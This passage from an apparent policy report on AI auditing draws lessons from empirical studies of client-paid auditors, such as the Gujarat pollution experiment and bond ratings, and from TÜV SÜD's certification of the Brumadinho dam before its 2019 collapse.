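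Insurers selling the small policies now available often run simulated tests to estimate a model's error rate, which amounts to a basic audit. But with at most $50 million at stake, an insurer would be unlikely to spend $1 million on one of the deeper audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. By the formula above, the audit would have to lower the yearly chance of a full payout by at least two percentage points to be worth the money.

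### What cyber insurance suggests

Cyber insurance is the closest recent test of whether insurers make computer systems safer, and its record is modest. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers had hoped. For years insurers had competed for customers with low prices and short questionnaires. After ransomware gangs caused heavy losses around 2020, many insurers began to require basic protections, such as a second proof of identity when staff log in.

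That change supports the idea that insurers demand more when they are losing money. It does not show how many attacks the demands prevented, because firms were also improving their security for other reasons. Insurers may also act slowly, since they tightened their terms only after paying for many attacks. An AI insurer could learn from ordinary claims in the same way, but for the worst catastrophes the first claim would come too late.

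## Does being hired by the audited firm change what auditors report?

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the most direct test so far of whether auditors slant their reports to please the firms that hire them. The researchers repeated inspections at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat and compared the results. This method can reveal a wrong inspection sooner than waiting for a claim, as an insurer does.

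### Gujarat's old audit system

Gujarat produces about 19% of India's manufacturing output and contains three of the country's five most polluted rivers. In 1996 the state's High Court, dissatisfied with government inspections, required the dirtier plants to hire private auditors. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gas, and sent a report to the plant and the state pollution regulator.

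The system already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for client-paid AI auditors. Every member of an audit team needed a relevant degree, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plant owners all told the economists that the reports were unreliable. Taking and analysing the required samples at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, then roughly $800. But plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

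### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Working with the regulator, the economists randomly moved 233 of them to a new audit system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. Random selection made the two groups similar at the start, so a large difference between them later would probably come from the new system.

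In the new system, the economists assigned each plant a random auditor, whom the plant had to accept. They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of the measurements and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges checked 20% of the auditors' readings by taking their own. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

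The pool's money came from research funds rather than a levy on the plants, so the experiment shows how auditors behave when a pool pays them, but not whether an industry would willingly pay into one or try to control it.

### How the back-checks revealed the truth

The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points and with the same methods as the auditors, typically about ten days later. They arrived unannounced, and they had no clients to protect because they never audited plants of this class. Near the end of the second year, they also back-checked plants in the old system, without warning the auditors there.

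A single mismatch proves little, because a plant's pollution varies from day to day. But random variation should make an auditor's reading too high about as often as too low. If auditors' readings are lower on average across hundreds of pairs, something other than chance must be lowering them.

The plants could have been partly responsible, since they knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day. But plants in both systems could do this, and those in the new system had more reason to, so this would tend to hide the new system's benefits.

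### What the auditors had hidden

The back-checks gave the clearest evidence for dust from boiler chimneys, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit and 7% above it. The back-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

The cluster alone doesn't prove that auditors lied, because plants might have cleaned up just enough to pass, or the regulator might have set a limit that most plants could barely meet. But then the back-checks would have found the same cluster, and they did not. They also found more plants with very little dust than the auditors had reported. An auditor gains nothing by making a clean plant look dirtier, so some auditors probably wrote down a safe-looking number without measuring anything.

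Auditors in the new system reported much more accurately:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The new system removed about four-fifths of the false passes, but the dust readings still clustered below the limit more than they should have.

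About three in ten plants in each group filed no report in a given year, and the dirtiest plants may have had the most reason not to file. When the economists adjusted for differences between the plants that filed and those that did not, the estimated fall in false passes went from 23 percentage points to 19. Missing reports therefore cannot explain most of the improvement.

### Did the plants pollute less?

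About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had filed no reports. They put different pollutants on one scale using standard deviations, which measure how widely readings vary. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. They think those extreme readings were real, because the same plants had a history of breaking the rules.

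The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions in pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases when it was over ten times the limit.

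Honest reports therefore changed plants' behaviour mainly when a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty. An AI developer that could ignore a bad audit without penalty would have little reason to change, much like a plant slightly over the limit.

The economists tentatively estimated that the new system cost an extra $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warned that the figures rest on strong assumptions, including about how much harm each unit of pollution does.

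### Which part of the new system worked?

The experiment cannot directly show the effect of each part of the new system, because every plant in that system got all the parts, and there were too few plants to test them separately. We therefore do not know what would happen if plants chose their auditors but a pool paid them, or if auditors were assigned by lottery but the plants paid them.

Duflo and colleagues infer from the second year that accuracy pay made auditors more truthful on its own. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system gradually fell, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because at the same time the economists drew auditors afresh and showed auditors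 how accurate their first-year readings had been.

Some audit firms worked in both systems, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. It is therefore unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. Higher fees are also unlikely to have made firms more honest in general, since a firm with more money could have done better work for all its clients.

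Back-checks may also work when the plant still chooses and pays its auditor. After the colleges made surprise visits to plants in the old system, audit firms whose clients had recently received one began to report more accurately in that system. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it is consistent with what the incentive model predicts when the chance of exposure (d) rises.

But they expect each part to do little by itself. With back-checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor more clients. With only a higher fee, auditors could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee did not cover the work. They also warn that two years may be too short to reveal every weakness, since back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

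### When Standard & Poor's began charging bond sellers

Bond ratings offer a different test, because Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issue bonds in July 1974. Its rival Moody's had charged issuers since 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978.

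When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. Safer companies don't explain the rise, because they should have raised Moody's ratings as well. S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a good rating. The rise cut the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year.

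The comparison shows that the switch changed S&P's ratings, but it doesn't show whether the earlier or later ratings were more accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. Besides changing who paid, the switch made issuers S&P's customers, and Jiang and colleagues think the higher ratings reflect the bargaining power that issuers gained as a result.

Investors can want inflated ratings too. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Financial rules make some investors set aside more capital when they hold poorly rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them buy a riskier, higher-yield bond while setting aside less. Changing who pays can therefore replace one bias with another. If AI developers' business customers paid for audits, for example, those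 that wanted to use a new model quickly might also prefer a lenient auditor.

### The rating agencies in 2008

The best-known failure of client-paid auditing involved collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), investments that bundle many debts, often mortgages. Between 2005 and 2007, S&P gave many CDOs its highest rating, AAA. By mid-2009 it had downgraded 80% of them to below investment grade, according to a 2012 draft of the Gujarat paper by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues.

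Honest mistakes could explain some of this, since many experts underestimated how far house prices might fall. But two studies suggest that commercial pressure also mattered. One found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged CDOs more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and that the gap between them predicted later downgrades. The other compared an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

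Scholl points out that the government had certified the rating agencies, much as it would license IVOs to audit AI developers. He argues that certification did little to restrain the agencies, because any penalty for bad ratings would come years later and be too small to threaten their survival.

The ratings still had some predictive value. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) found that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years. It concluded that charging issuers produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, despite the conflict of interest.

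Ratings can rank bonds correctly even if they are inflated. If an agency raises every rating by two steps, the safest bonds still have the highest ratings. An investor choosing between two bonds may need only the ranking, but people living below a dam need to know whether it is safe enough. A lenient auditor could rank ten dams correctly and still pass three that should fail.

Ownership can be a source of bias, as well as fees. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P to companies in which Moody's two large long-term shareholders had important investments. Those shareholders together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Paying auditors from a pooled fund would not remove this pressure if an AI auditor and an AI developer had the same investors.

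### Competition among vehicle testers

Drivers in New York State choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. The state fixes the price, so a garage cannot openly charge more for a pass. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 to see whether competition made the garages more lenient.

Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more competitor meant that about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first competitor had the largest effect, about three times the average.

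Bennett and colleagues accounted for each car's model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood, because stations in busy areas might see better cars. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had competitors nearby. Mechanics could hide faults by clearing a car's computer, and the test rules made this easier for cars built between 1996 and 2000. Competition raised the pass rate for these cars but hardly affected it for newer ones.

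The garages had a good reason to please drivers. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. The test brought in only $11 or $27, depending on the area, but servicing and repairing one popular model cost over $2,200 a year. New stations, which still needed to attract customers, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones.

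In the incentive model, V therefore consisted mostly of repair business. Brundage and colleagues' rule that an auditor's fee should never depend on its findings would not have helped, since the test fee was already fixed. Their ban on advising the audited company would do more, because an AI auditor could no longer hope to earn more from consulting than from the audit.

In 2010, state officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of the stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The leniency that Bennett and colleagues measured persisted despite this supervision, although it might have been worse without the checks.

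Since the driver always paid, the study cannot show whether tests would be more honest if the state paid. It does show that giving customers more auditors to choose from can make auditors more lenient. This weakens Hadfield and Clark's case for letting private regulators compete.

Competition sometimes reduces misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research in which companies facing more competition spent more on safety and had fewer injuries. Those companies sold ordinary products, and the ones that misbehaved did worse against their competitors afterward. But a driver with a polluting car may reward an inspector's misconduct by choosing one who will pass the car anyway. Competition between auditors is therefore more likely to help if their customer wants accurate results.

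### Who pays for factory labour audits

Many clothing, electronics and toy brands hire auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, unpaid wages and unsafe buildings. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

Of the four studies, this one comes closest to separating the effect of who pays the auditor from the effect of who chooses the auditor. Sometimes the brand paid for the audit and sometimes the factory or its agent did, but the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that paid usually could not choose a lenient auditor.

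Auditors reported about 6.5 violations on average when the brand paid and about 5.9, or 8% fewer, when the factory or its agent paid. The comparison was between audits of the same factory, so the gap does not merely reflect differences between factories. It also accounted for the size of the audit team and how many times the company had already audited the factory.

The result still calls for some caution. Brands did not choose at random who would pay, although people in the industry said the choice did not depend on a factory's record. Nobody back-checked these audits, so a longer list of violations was not necessarily more accurate.

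Other differences between audits mattered about as much as who paid. Auditors reported 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had inspected the factory before. Teams with at least one woman reported 6% or 7% more violations than all-male teams. Each additional training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so about four extra courses would offset the difference between factory-paid and brand-paid audits.

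This suggests that payment alone has a fairly small effect when someone other than the audited firm chooses the auditor. But even a small effect can matter if the unreported violation is a locked fire exit. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan as meeting a respected labour standard. A few weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of whom were trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

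The usefulness of an audit depends on more than its strictness. In a follow-up study, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that factories improved more when the auditors were highly trained and the monitoring programme signalled cooperation. A hostile auditor might find more faults but persuade fewer managers to fix them.

### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Under Gujarat's old system, auditors known for accuracy could charge somewhat higher prices even though the plants hired them, which offers some support for the view that a reputation for honesty is worth money. But according to Duflo and colleagues, many of the auditors the regulator respected most had reduced or stopped their audit work to concentrate on environmental consulting. The researchers' model of the market suggests one reason is that a reputation for leniency also attracts clients, and an auditor who takes no measurements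 can charge less.

Reputation might work better where there are only a few auditors. According to the published version of the Gujarat study, such markets give auditors better incentives, but even very concentrated American markets have failed to keep reports reliable without oversight. A handful of agencies dominated bond rating before 2008, yet many of their ratings proved unreliable. The failures of large accounting firms also suggest that having few auditors is not enough.

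Readers of an audit can sometimes correct for its bias. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with a longer relationship with a rating agency got better ratings but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they demanded a higher return on those companies' bonds than the ratings alone would justify. A family that distrusts a dam's safety certificate can't get compensated for the risk in this way.

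### From hundreds of factories to six AI companies

The four studies changed different parts of the audit arrangement:

| Study | Who paid | Who chose the auditor | Checks on the auditor | Difference in the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | Changed | Changed | Changed | False passes fell from 29% of readings to about 5% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Changed | Issuers gained influence | No change studied | Ratings rose by about 20% of a category |
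| Bennett and colleagues | Always the driver | Always the driver, with more or fewer stations nearby | No change studied | Each extra competitor passed about one in 100 cars that should have failed |
| Short and colleagues | Varied | Nearly always the brand | No change studied | 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid |

The measures differ too much to compare exactly, but the pattern supports deciding who pays auditors separately from who chooses them. It gives little reason to think a pooled fund would help much if developers could still pick their auditors.

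An AI auditor would probably feel more pressure from each client than an auditor in Gujarat did. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants a year, so a team with 15 equal clients would lose about 7% of its income if one left, while an AI auditor with three equal clients would lose a third. However, a developer with only two or three qualified auditors to choose from would have fewer chances to find a lenient one. The New York results suggest that having fewer auditors would reduce leniency, but the first competitor had the largest effect there, so even two auditors might be enough to create pressure to be lenient.

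Having so few companies would make checking easier in one respect, because a fund could back-check all six in the White House accord every year instead of a random fifth. At $1 million per repeat audit, this would cost $6 million a year. One audit can contain hundreds of tests, so a second team could repeat them and find out whether the first had invented or distorted its results.

An AI auditor's conclusion would be harder to check. The back-checkers in Gujarat could compare their readings with a legal limit, but AI auditors have few agreed standards, so two honest teams could get the same test results and disagree about whether to release the model. A back-check would expose a false measurement much more reliably than a lenient judgement.

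AI auditors would also need longer to learn how a company works than auditors who measure dust from factory chimneys. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than one year when learning about a client takes a lot of work. But bond issuers that had long relationships with their rating agencies tended to get better ratings, and auditors who returned to the same factory reported fewer violations. A fund could keep an auditor at the same developer for several years and send a different team for the back-checks.

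Auditors might also behave differently when a false pass could kill people. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) finds that competition between many small firms need not lead to misconduct if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response. A mechanic who clears a fault code is unlikely to picture a victim, but an engineer who certifies a dam may be able to see the houses below it. None of the four studies tested whether picturing victims makes auditors more honest. Nobody could ethically run such an experiment with real dams, so the evidence has to come from dams that failed after an auditor approved them.

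## How an owner-paid auditor certified the Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, collapsed within seconds and killed 270 people. Brazilian prosecutors count 272 victims because two of the dead were pregnant. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable. The mining company Vale, which owned the dam, chose and paid the auditor. Investigators later seized the auditor's internal emails, which show how engineers who doubted the dam's stability came to approve it.

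### How a tailings dam can turn to liquid

Mines grind ore to powder, extract the metal and store the wet waste (tailings) behind a dam. Vale's Dam I dated from 1976 and eventually stood 86 metres high. Its builders used the upstream method. Each time the basin filled, they raised a new bank on top of the tailings already inside. This method is cheap because it needs little new material, but it leaves much of the dam resting on tailings.

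Loose, wet tailings can bear a heavy load while their grains press against one another. A disturbance can make the grains shift closer together. If the water between them cannot escape in time, it takes on the weight, the grains lose contact and the mass begins to flow. Engineers call this liquefaction, and it can happen with almost no warning. At Brumadinho the sirens also failed, and the mud buried the mine's canteen just after workers had sat down to lunch.

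To judge how close a slope is to sliding, engineers calculate its factor of safety:

factor of safety = strength resisting a slide ÷ load driving it

A slope with a safety factor of 1.0 is on the point of failing. Engineers want a margin above that because they estimate the strength from a limited number of samples and may get it wrong. Suppose their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15%. The chance that the true factor is below 1 is then about 6% if they calculate a factor of 1.3, and about 29% if they calculate 1.09.

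### The auditors who refused

Twice a year, the owner of a Brazilian mining dam had to send a specialist auditor's declaration of stability to the National Mining Agency, the federal regulator. Without one, the owner had to stop operating the dam, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026). An auditor's refusal could therefore cost Vale far more than any audit fee.

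Vale had already dismissed the consulting company Tractebel, some months before the collapse, for refusing to certify Dam I, according to Reuters reporting cited in Jasi's *Brazil dam collapse prosecutors investigate collusion*. The BBC's *Brazil dam* reports that two companies refused and lost the work. Prosecutors allege that Vale repeatedly pressed inspectors to approve substandard dams and replaced those who would not.

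TÜV SÜD stood to lose more than its audit fee. The BBC reported that its contracts with Vale at and around the site were worth €4 million. One of these contracts, from December 2017, was to study liquefaction at the dam and propose solutions. Vale was therefore paying the same firm to help fix the dam and to judge whether it was safe, much as New York's garages both test cars and repair them.

On 13 May 2018 a TÜV SÜD engineer wrote that the liquefaction study was nearly finished but "everything points that it won't pass". The engineer put the minimum safety factor at 1.3 and noted that, strictly, the firm could not sign a declaration for a lower result, and that without a declaration the mine would shut at once. The engineer also expected Vale to ask whether TÜV SÜD would sign anyway. Prosecutors say that a panel of international experts convened by Vale had recommended the same minimum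 in 2017.

Two days later, another message warned that the results left the firm "in a very vulnerable position". People suing TÜV SÜD say employees also wrote that month about the risk of losing Vale's contracts if they refused, according to TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*.

### How 1.09 became a pass

TÜV SÜD sent Vale a 126-page audit in August 2018. *English-Language Summary of the Last Safety Audit of the Failed Dam*, by the American consultant Emerman (2019), explains how the auditors reached their conclusion. They calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for the "undrained" case, in which water cannot escape from the tailings quickly enough to relieve the pressure. They then used 1.05 as the pass mark, because earlier research had suggested that a 5% margin would cover any error in the method of calculation, and concluded that the dam was stable.

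Emerman objects that the strength of the tailings was the larger uncertainty. Even a perfect calculation gives the wrong answer if the tailings are weaker than assumed, and TÜV SÜD had assumed average strength instead of a cautious low value. Emerman compares the dam's safety factor of 1.09 with the 1.5 that Canadian guidelines recommend. Engineers often accept lower factors for unusual conditions, so 1.3 is a fairer comparison, but 1.09 is well below that too.

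The audit also described data that could not support such a narrow margin. Some gauges showed water levels above ground level, and many readings were missing. The instruments that measure sideways movement were not correctly installed. Cows had damaged most of the internal drainage tubes. Earlier audits had reported the drainage faults, but Vale had not fixed them. TÜV SÜD recommended repairs and better monitoring but approved the dam without requiring them first.

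Many auditors in Gujarat had probably invented their readings. TÜV SÜD instead reported the unfavourable result and lowered the threshold for passing. This kind of leniency is easier to defend afterwards, because an engineer can call it a professional judgement.

The approval also came with conditions. In a 2019 statement, TÜV SÜD said that its declaration described the dam only as it was when the company sent the document to Vale, and that it had told Vale in its report to avoid drilling, heavy machinery and detonations. A canteen worker below the dam would have had no reason to know about these conditions. In November 2018, a TÜV SÜD employee still wrote that the dam had "a liquefaction problem".

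TÜV SÜD's leniency apparently went well beyond one report. Two months after the collapse, the firm told Vale that its experts could not confirm the stability of nine dams because their calculations had relied on "optimistic choices of parameters".

### What is alleged, and how the companies answer

The SEC, the American financial regulator, sued Vale because its shares trade in the United States and it had assured investors that auditors had certified all its dams as stable. In its complaint, the SEC (2022) alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates since 2016. Vale denied this, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Brazilian Miner Vale Over ‘False and Misleading’ Claims About Safety* (2022).

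Vale settled the SEC's case before it reached a verdict, agreeing to pay a $25 million penalty and $30.9 million in repaid gains and interest, according to the SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023). Vale neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, and the SEC agreed not to oppose the dismissal of its claims of intentional fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023). The settlement therefore does not prove that Vale obtained the certificates by fraud. In Brazil, a Senate inquiry recommended charges against 14 people, most of them from Vale and two from TÜV SÜD, but it had no power to convict them.

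The documents themselves are better evidence. They show the safety factor TÜV SÜD calculated, the minimum it accepted and what its staff feared, but they do not establish who made the final decision or how much Vale's senior managers knew.

Vale has said that no report or audit mentioned an imminent risk of collapse and that local and foreign specialists had certified the dam. But the certificates are poor evidence of safety if Vale had dismissed the specialists who would not sign them.

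TÜV SÜD says that its declarations were lawful, that the dam was stable when they were issued and that an official inspection in November 2018 found no safety problem. It also says that qualified engineers in Brazil prepared the declarations and that the German parent company had no part in them.

The physical cause remains in dispute. Experts appointed by Vale's lawyers concluded in 2019 that slow movement inside the dam and heavy rain had weakened it until it liquefied. In court in 2021, TÜV SÜD called blasting a plausible cause, according to Der Spiegel's *Dammbruch in Brasilien*. Brazil's federal police blamed drilling that injected water into the dam, as Gazeta's *STJ mantém ações contra funcionários por rompimento da barragem em Brumadinho* reports. If the police are right, TÜV SÜD can argue that Vale ignored its conditions, but the dam had very little safety margin if one borehole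 could destroy it.

### Why the threat of liability did not prevent it

Under the incentive model, signing appears to have been a bad bet for TÜV SÜD as a company. Victims and two municipalities are now claiming more than €600 million from it. Even if refusing to sign would have lost it the whole €4 million in contracts, signing made financial sense only if the chance of having to pay those claims was below about 0.7%. The true threshold was probably lower, because part of the €4 million would have covered the cost of the work, unless TÜV SÜD hoped for much more business from Vale.

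TÜV SÜD may have certified the dam anyway for several reasons. A dam with a thin safety margin can stand for years, so the engineers may have expected this one to hold. The Brazilian office would have felt the loss of Vale's business immediately, while the parent company would face most of the cost of a disaster. Compensation is also slow and uncertain. Almost eight years after the collapse, the court in Munich has not decided whether TÜV SÜD owes anything.

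Vale had even more to lose, and in 2021 it agreed to pay about €5.8 billion for the social and environmental damage. It could afford to pay, and it had had a recent warning. In 2015 a tailings dam at Mariana, owned by a company that Vale half-owned, collapsed and killed 19 people. Vale's managers may have misjudged the danger at Brumadinho rather than knowingly accepted it. Either way, the prospect of paying for a disaster did not make Vale repair the dam in time.

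### What would have broken the chain?

David Chambers, a geophysicist who heads a group that advises communities on mining, told Jasi that mining companies should pay for inspections by firms that the regulator selects. Under that arrangement, Vale could not have replaced an auditor that refused to sign. The regulator would also have had to exclude firms that, like TÜV SÜD, did other work for Vale. An assigned auditor would have faced the same broken instruments but could have withheld approval until Vale repaired them.

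A duty to report refusals would have been a smaller reform. If Tractebel had been required to tell the National Mining Agency that it would not certify Dam I, the agency would have known which dam to examine even before it received TÜV SÜD's approval. Vale might have avoided such a report by dropping a hesitant auditor before it formally refused. The duty would therefore have to cover every change of auditor and every calculated result below the expected minimum, and the auditor would have to report directly to the agency.

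Back-checks could have worked without a second visit to the dam. Another engineer could have read the August 2018 audit, seen the safety factor of 1.09 and asked why the pass mark was 1.05. The low pass mark would have been easy to spot because dam engineers were familiar with a figure of 1.3.

Jasi reports that the agency employed only 34 field inspectors, 20 of whom specialised in dams, in a country with about 770 dams. That is nearly 40 dams per specialist. If a thorough review took one specialist a month, reviewing every dam once would take them more than three years.

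The agency therefore relied on the auditors' declarations and on data that the mining companies entered themselves. After the collapse, the agency said Vale had failed to report problems at the dam in June 2018, and that the agency would have acted if it had known. More inspectors would have helped only if they had studied the calculations and the raw data. An inspector walking along the top of a dam cannot see how strong the tailings are inside, which may be why the inspection that TÜV SÜD cites found nothing wrong.

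A duty to report auditors' refusals to certify dams would probably have achieved the most for the least money. Twenty specialists could not examine 770 dams closely, but they could have examined the few that an auditor had declined to certify. Assigning auditors would have given stronger protection in the long run, because reporting refusals achieves nothing once auditors stop refusing.

### New rules for dams and reviewers

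Brazil first addressed the design of the dams. A federal law of September 2020 banned upstream tailings dams and ordered owners to decommission the existing ones. Removing these dams protects people downstream even if auditors are lenient. The law also raised the maximum fine to 1 billion reais. Many owners missed the first decommissioning deadline, in February 2022.

The mining agency also made 1.3 a binding minimum for the undrained case, so auditors can no longer choose their own. Minas Gerais went further and required safety auditors to obtain state accreditation. The owner still chooses and pays the auditor, as with the British panel of reservoir engineers.

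Mining companies, investors and the United Nations Environment Programme responded by publishing the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management in August 2020. If a dam's failure would have very high or extreme consequences, the standard requires the mining company to appoint an independent review board of senior experts. These experts must state in writing that they follow good practice in avoiding conflicts of interest. They report to a senior company executive who is answerable for the dam's safety.

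The standard also requires a separate safety review of these dams at least every five years, and the same contractor may not do two in a row. The company must publish a summary of the important findings. Rotation would have given a second firm a chance to question TÜV SÜD's pass mark, though a dam already close to failing could collapse before the next review.

Under the standard, the mining company chooses and pays the reviewers. Vale's international panel shows the weakness of this arrangement. If the prosecutors' account is correct, the panel's independent experts recommended the right minimum in 2017, but Vale obtained a certificate the following year for a dam that did not meet it. A review board needs a way to alert the regulator when the company ignores its advice.

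### The court cases in late 2026

Nobody has yet been convicted over the collapse, and three sets of proceedings continue:

| Proceedings | Who faces them | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial in Brazil | Vale, TÜV SÜD and 16 individuals | Hearings under way, with sessions planned until May 2027 |
| Civil claim in Munich | TÜV SÜD | Court hearing engineers as witnesses; ruling not expected before 2027 |
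| Criminal investigation in Munich | Staff at TÜV SÜD's German headquarters | No charges yet |

A Brazilian court began hearing trial evidence in February 2026, with 76 sessions planned, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Justiça inicia audiências sobre rompimento de barragem em Brumadinho* (2026). In April a higher court voted 3 to 2 to restore Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, to the list of defendants. Gazeta's *STJ tem maioria para que ex-CEO da Vale volte à condição de* reports that, according to his lawyers, he had taken over only 17 months before the collapse and had ordered extra audits of every dam. One dissenting judge argued that the head of a company with more than 500 dams could not personally check the raw data for each.

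In June the same court unanimously refused to stop the cases against engineers from both companies. Their lawyers had argued that the police finding about drilling contradicted the original charges. The judges left that technical dispute for the trial.

The Munich court wants to know what a German engineer at TÜV SÜD knew about the dam. The claimants' lawyer says that Brazilian staff presented their concerns to this engineer before the firm decided to certify it. A Brazilian engineer testified in December that the two had not discussed technical questions, according to Antenne Bayern's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*. *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026) reports that the court has also appointed a geotechnical expert to advise whether a safety factor of 1.09 was enough.

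In early 2026, people affected by the disaster said that most of them had received no individual compensation because Vale was appealing against rulings in their favour (Correio Braziliense, *Tragédia de Brumadinho*, 2026). In November, the president of Brazil's Supreme Court released emergency payments that Vale is also contesting (Mendes, *Fachin suspende decisão do STJ e libera benefício a vítimas de Brumadinho*, 2026).

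The German criminal investigation may run out of time. It opened in October 2019, but German media reported that prosecutors first collected evidence at TÜV SÜD's headquarters in 2024. The prosecutors attribute the delay to the size of the case and the difficulty of obtaining and translating Brazilian documents. They expect to finish by early 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany (re role in Brumadinho dam collapse)*. If they bring charges then, the court will have about two years to admit the case before a ten-year limit expires.

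## How well do government inspectors perform?

Vale could drop an auditor who refused to certify its dam, but it could not have dropped a government inspector. This makes it easier for government inspectors to be honest, but they can still overlook dangers, and their agencies can still ignore warnings. Researchers have measured the effects of inspections in workplaces and factories, where injuries and pollution are common enough to count. Dams and reactors rarely fail, so the best evidence on their inspections comes from official inquiries into what inspectors missed.

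### Random workplace inspections in California

Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had a serious accident. Injuries usually fall after a bad year anyway, so an inspection can appear to work even if it achieved nothing.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which allowed a fairer test of the effects of inspections. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not chosen. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18% for injuries and from 8% to 51% for costs.

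The economists counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often make a firm keep better logs, so the logs can show more injuries after a visit even if the workplace has become safer.

In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) said that the improvement lasted at least five years. He very roughly estimated that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs and lost production and earnings over that time. Inspected firms were no more likely to close than the others. The economists detected no loss of jobs, wages or sales, but the sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out an 8% fall.

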